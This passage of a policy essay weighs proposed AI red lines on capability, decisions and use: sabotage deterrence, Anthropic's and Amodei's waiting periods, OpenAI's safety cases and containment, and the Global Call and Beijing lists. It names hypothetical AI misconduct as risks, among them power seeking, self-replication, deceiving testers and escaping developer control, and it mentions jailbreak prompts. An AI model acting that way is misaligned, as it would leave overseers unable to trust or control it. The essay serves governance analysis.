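The developer would have made more than two years' worth of progress before anyone stopped it, and would still have copies of the models it had built.

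Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed meaning) would be too vague, but they think governments could clarify the rest by talking. If talking failed, the rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

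These comparisons are weaker than they look. The threat against a blackout is a line on use, and even a vague line on use has an obvious starting point because a blackout is visible, whereas a recursion happens out of sight inside a company's computers. Courts can work with the word "reasonable" because a judge hears both sides and decides, but the United States and China have no judge to decide between them. Sabotage that stays secret is also a poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some attacks precisely because training runs often go wrong anyway, which makes the damage look like an accident, and a developer that blames its own software will not learn that it has crossed a line.

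### Whether sabotage would deter

A state that detects recursive self-improvement must also be able to stop it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can recover from sabotage of a training run by going back to the last good saved copy of the model. In war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

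Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses it. A state that continues and suffers sabotage also loses it, so it might as well continue. Some invented numbers make the point. Say that winning the race is worth 100 to a state and that its rivals would succeed in sabotaging the attempt 80 percent of the time:

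racing: 0.2 × 100 = 20

giving up: 0

The state races, although it will probably fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still steer a state toward less dangerous methods, because rivals would sabotage the riskiest research most severely. The example supports them if the state has a slower, permitted way of developing AI. If that is worth 30, it beats racing. But the state has to believe that its rivals will leave the slower project alone. If it expects them to sabotage that project half the time, the project is worth only 15, and racing is better again. So the scheme depends as much on assurance as on the ability to do damage, and a rival that can't see the trigger clearly can't give much assurance.

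MIRI proposes moving the red line back to the factories that make advanced chips, or to the concentration of chips in data centers, both of which outsiders can watch. This would turn a line on a decision into a line on capability, and MIRI acknowledges that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Waiting periods and reviews

In 2026 AI companies and their employees proposed checks on some of the same decisions, without any threat of sabotage. In July, 1,171 employees, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that companies could be close to automating AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but didn't propose a limit. It said that industry and governments might need the option to buy time,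 and that the world lacked the means to do so.

On November 30 Amodei proposed a more definite rule as part of an outline for legislation. He would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to observe a "speed limit" by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

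Anthropic adopted a shorter wait on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

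This trigger is much clearer than a recursion because nobody has to decide how automated the research has become. Anthropic knows the day training ended and can record when researchers first use the model, so an evaluator with access to the logs can compare the two dates. The wait between them gives the company's staff time to test a model before it influences its successors. The trigger still depends on some judgment, since Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier.

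Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that 14 days is far too short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. The waits would then add up to:

Anthropic's rule: 6 × 14 = 84 days

the proposed law: 6 × 60 to 6 × 90 = 360 to 540 days

The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and an experiment. That is a reasonable defense of a company acting alone, but 84 days at most gives a government little time to act. Even the longer wait gains only a year or so.

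OpenAI puts its checks at other points. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually be as thorough as the safety arguments aircraft makers and nuclear plants have to provide, but admits this will be difficult.

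OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. During research, the company keeps the model in a sealed-off environment with no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI reviews whether the model behaves as intended before staff get it, and monitors it closely afterward. The company reviews the model again before release, when misuse by the public becomes a concern.

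These checks fall on decisions that people make on identifiable days, but outsiders would see few of the breaches.

| Decision | Check proposed or adopted | Who would see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a large reinforcement learning run | Safety documentation first, as OpenAI proposes | The developer's staff, and outside assessors if their access covers it |
| Give a new model to staff | OpenAI's review | The same people |
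| Use a new model to help build the next | 14 days' wait at Anthropic, 60 to 90 under the proposed law | The same people, and a regulator if the law requires records |
| Hand AI research over to AI entirely | Sabotage by rival states | The developer, and rivals with excellent spies or inspectors |
| Release a model | OpenAI's review | Everyone sees the release, but few can judge the review |
| Launch a national project to dominate rivals | Sabotage by rival states | Satellites show the site but not its purpose |

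Outside assessors have begun working inside the companies. Anthropic has evaluators in place, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. They are to work on site in a secure environment, under rules for settling disputes and publishing their findings. This is an improvement on reading a company's own reports, though the company still helps decide what the assessors examine.

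None of this lets China or the United States see what the other's companies are doing. Amodei welcomed a new hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but each government will choose what to report.

### Limits on what people may do with AI

Red lines on use forbid certain uses of a model without restricting the model itself. The EU's AI Act, which also sets a compute threshold, bans some practices outright. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists several: using AI to manipulate people subliminally, exploit their vulnerabilities, give them social scores, or sort them indiscriminately by physical characteristics. The Act also bans some uses of cameras and software to identify people at a distance in real time.

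Most of these bans cover selling a system for the forbidden practice as well as using it, so a regulator can sometimes act before anyone suffers harm. They also depend heavily on purpose, like the test in the chemical weapons treaty. The police may not scan a crowd's faces just to see who is there, but in some cases they may scan them with the same equipment to find a missing child. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it leaves out most of the uses that one government might threaten another over.

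In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides for no penalties or inspections. Outsiders can't examine a nuclear command system to see whether its software requires a person's approval, so a breach might become visible only after missiles had been launched.

The agreement may hold anyway, because neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. But it leaves open how much of the decision remains with a person. A commander with a few minutes to act and a recommendation from an AI system that has usually been right is formally in control, as are reviewers who approve targets in seconds.

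Anthropic, a private company, tried to enforce limits on use through a contract. Its $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, ruled out using its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but in early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift the limits. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to keep the same limits, according to the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Defense Secretary Hegseth labeled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company went to court.

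The department then moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers and planned to move the rest by October, so Anthropic lost most of the work that its limits would have covered. The dispute shows how little one supplier can restrict use when the buyer has alternatives. Such limits would be much stronger if every leading developer insisted on them or if Congress wrote them into law. Even then, someone would have to monitor what a military does on its classified networks, and a supplier may be unable to.

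### Two lists that mix the layers

The best-known lists of AI red lines include limits on capability, decisions and use. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have endorsed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW during the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons. The organizers offer ten examples of red lines but don't endorse particular ones.

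| Example in the Global Call | What it would forbid | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Handing launch authority or other critical command decisions to AI | A decision about use, made before any launch |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Deploying and using weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Decision to deploy, and use |
| Mass surveillance | Using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | Use |
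| Human impersonation | Deploying or using AI that passes for a person without saying so | Decision to deploy, and use |
| Children's safety | Making sexual abuse material and manipulating minors, with a review before release of AI for children | Use, plus a check on the decision to release |
| Superhuman persuasion | Deploying AI that persuades better than experts and that somebody uses to manipulate large populations | Capability and use together |
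| Malicious cyber use | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Decision to release, triggered by capability |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps develop such weapons | Decision to deploy, triggered by capability |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying AI able to copy or greatly improve itself without authorization | Capability |
| Termination | Developing AI that people can't shut down at once if they lose control of it | Capability |

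The organizers call the first six examples limits on "uses" and the last four limits on "behaviors", meaning what a system can do. That division doesn't match the layers very well, because two of the four limits on behaviors forbid a developer to release or deploy a system, while the other two forbid the developer to build it at all. A company could train a dangerous hacking model and still comply with the example on cyberattacks if it never released or deployed the model, but it would violate the example on self-replication just by building a self-replicating model.

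The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) wrote a shorter list, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Line in the Beijing statement | What it says AI must not do | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Capability |
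| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Use, but by the AI system itself |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons treaties | Capability in the first half, use in the second |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | Capability |
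| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | Capability |

The Beijing list leans more toward capability than the Global Call does. OpenAI's Astra probably crosses the Beijing list's line on cyberattacks, but the example in the Global Call forbids only an "uncontrolled" release, which OpenAI can say its safeguards prevented. Anyone who supports both lists would have to say which rule applies.

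The line on power seeking has no counterpart in nuclear policy, because a bomb doesn't act by itself. It is also hard to define. The article on the OECD's site raises the question of whether an AI system that gathers more computing power for a harmless task has crossed it. It suggests defining power seeking as an action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in the future. An agent that rents more servers to finish a job on time might well meet that definition. Self-replication is easier to define, since it involves identifiable actions.

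The red line on deception protects the others. If a model can reliably mislead its testers, they can no longer trust any test result showing that it has not crossed the other lines. The nearest equivalent in Iran's case is the work at Parchin that undermined inspectors' ability to check what had happened there. Officials ordered that work, however, while a model might deceive its testers without anyone asking it to.

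A government can mix layers if each line has its own means of detection and its own response. The Beijing scientists went some way toward this. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, to make developers demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines, and to keep systems out of world markets if their home country's rules fell short of a global standard. But they proposed the same package for all five lines. A regulator can learn from a training run's registration that a powerful model is coming, but much less about whether somebody later uses the model to break the biological weapons treaty.

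### A deadline that governments are about to miss

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them "operational" and robustly enforced by then. Its organizers' own plan had a more modest goal for that date, which was for either the UN General Assembly to invite negotiations or a group of willing countries to announce them. They had also hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce an agreed list.

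Less than four weeks remain before the Call's deadline, and governments have no such agreement. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported that on November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. His deadline falls almost a year after the Call's.

The organizers have made some progress. At all six of their workshops, held in five countries, participants raised the same six dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But the participants were presumably more sympathetic to red lines than most governments are, and agreeing on what is dangerous is much easier than agreeing on a numerical limit, who will inspect for violations and what the penalty will be.

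The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, does not address those harder questions. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promise to have outsiders test AI systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

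The Paris Call names no forbidden act and no response, so it is not a red line. Its promises could still help somebody enforce one later. With shared alerts, other governments would hear sooner about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and outside tests would give them a better idea of what models can do. Both depend on the signers' judgment of what is serious or appropriate.

### The case for each layer

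The risk of accidents is a strong argument for red lines on capability. If a model could escape its developer's control or help start a pandemic, it may not matter whether anyone decided to let it. The main practical difficulty, according to the OECD site's article, is that developers would have to prove that their systems will stay behind the line, and for many current language models they "probably" can't. Nobody fully understands how these models produce their answers, and users keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. A low average failure rate isn't enough when people are deliberately looking for failures.

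The article replies that this is the developers' problem. A nuclear plant's operator has to show that a disaster is extremely unlikely before switching the reactor on, even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that safe. The level of safety required should depend on what people need protection from, not on what companies can currently deliver. This position is consistent, but regulators who applied it strictly would have to stop many models that people already use. They would therefore need to reserve it for a few abilities whose misuse would be catastrophic.

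A red line on decisions can stop something dangerous while people can still change course, and it leaves existing models in use. It also gives developers a clear way to comply. A company that must wait 60 days knows when it may start, but one forbidden to build a model with a certain ability may find out too late that it has done so. However, outsiders rarely see the decision, as with Iran in 2003. Supporters can reply that domestic law can expose decisions that spies can't see, by requiring companies to keep logs and admit evaluators. This works between a government and its own developers, but rival governments would need an agreement on inspections, and the hotline between Washington and Beijing is far short of that.

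Red lines on use have the broadest support because they forbid only the things people object to. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation isn't binding, which probably made it easier to adopt. States can also comply easily with limits on use, since they may keep any model they like. The objection to these limits is that punishment comes after the harm, and that an AI system acting by itself has no user to punish.

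How serious this is depends on the use. A government that spies on its citizens with AI does so for years, and a court or an election can stop it, so a late response still does some good. A company whose agents cause damage through carelessness can be fined or sued, which gives it a reason to be more careful next time. A pandemic or a nuclear launch doesn't leave the same chance to do better next time.
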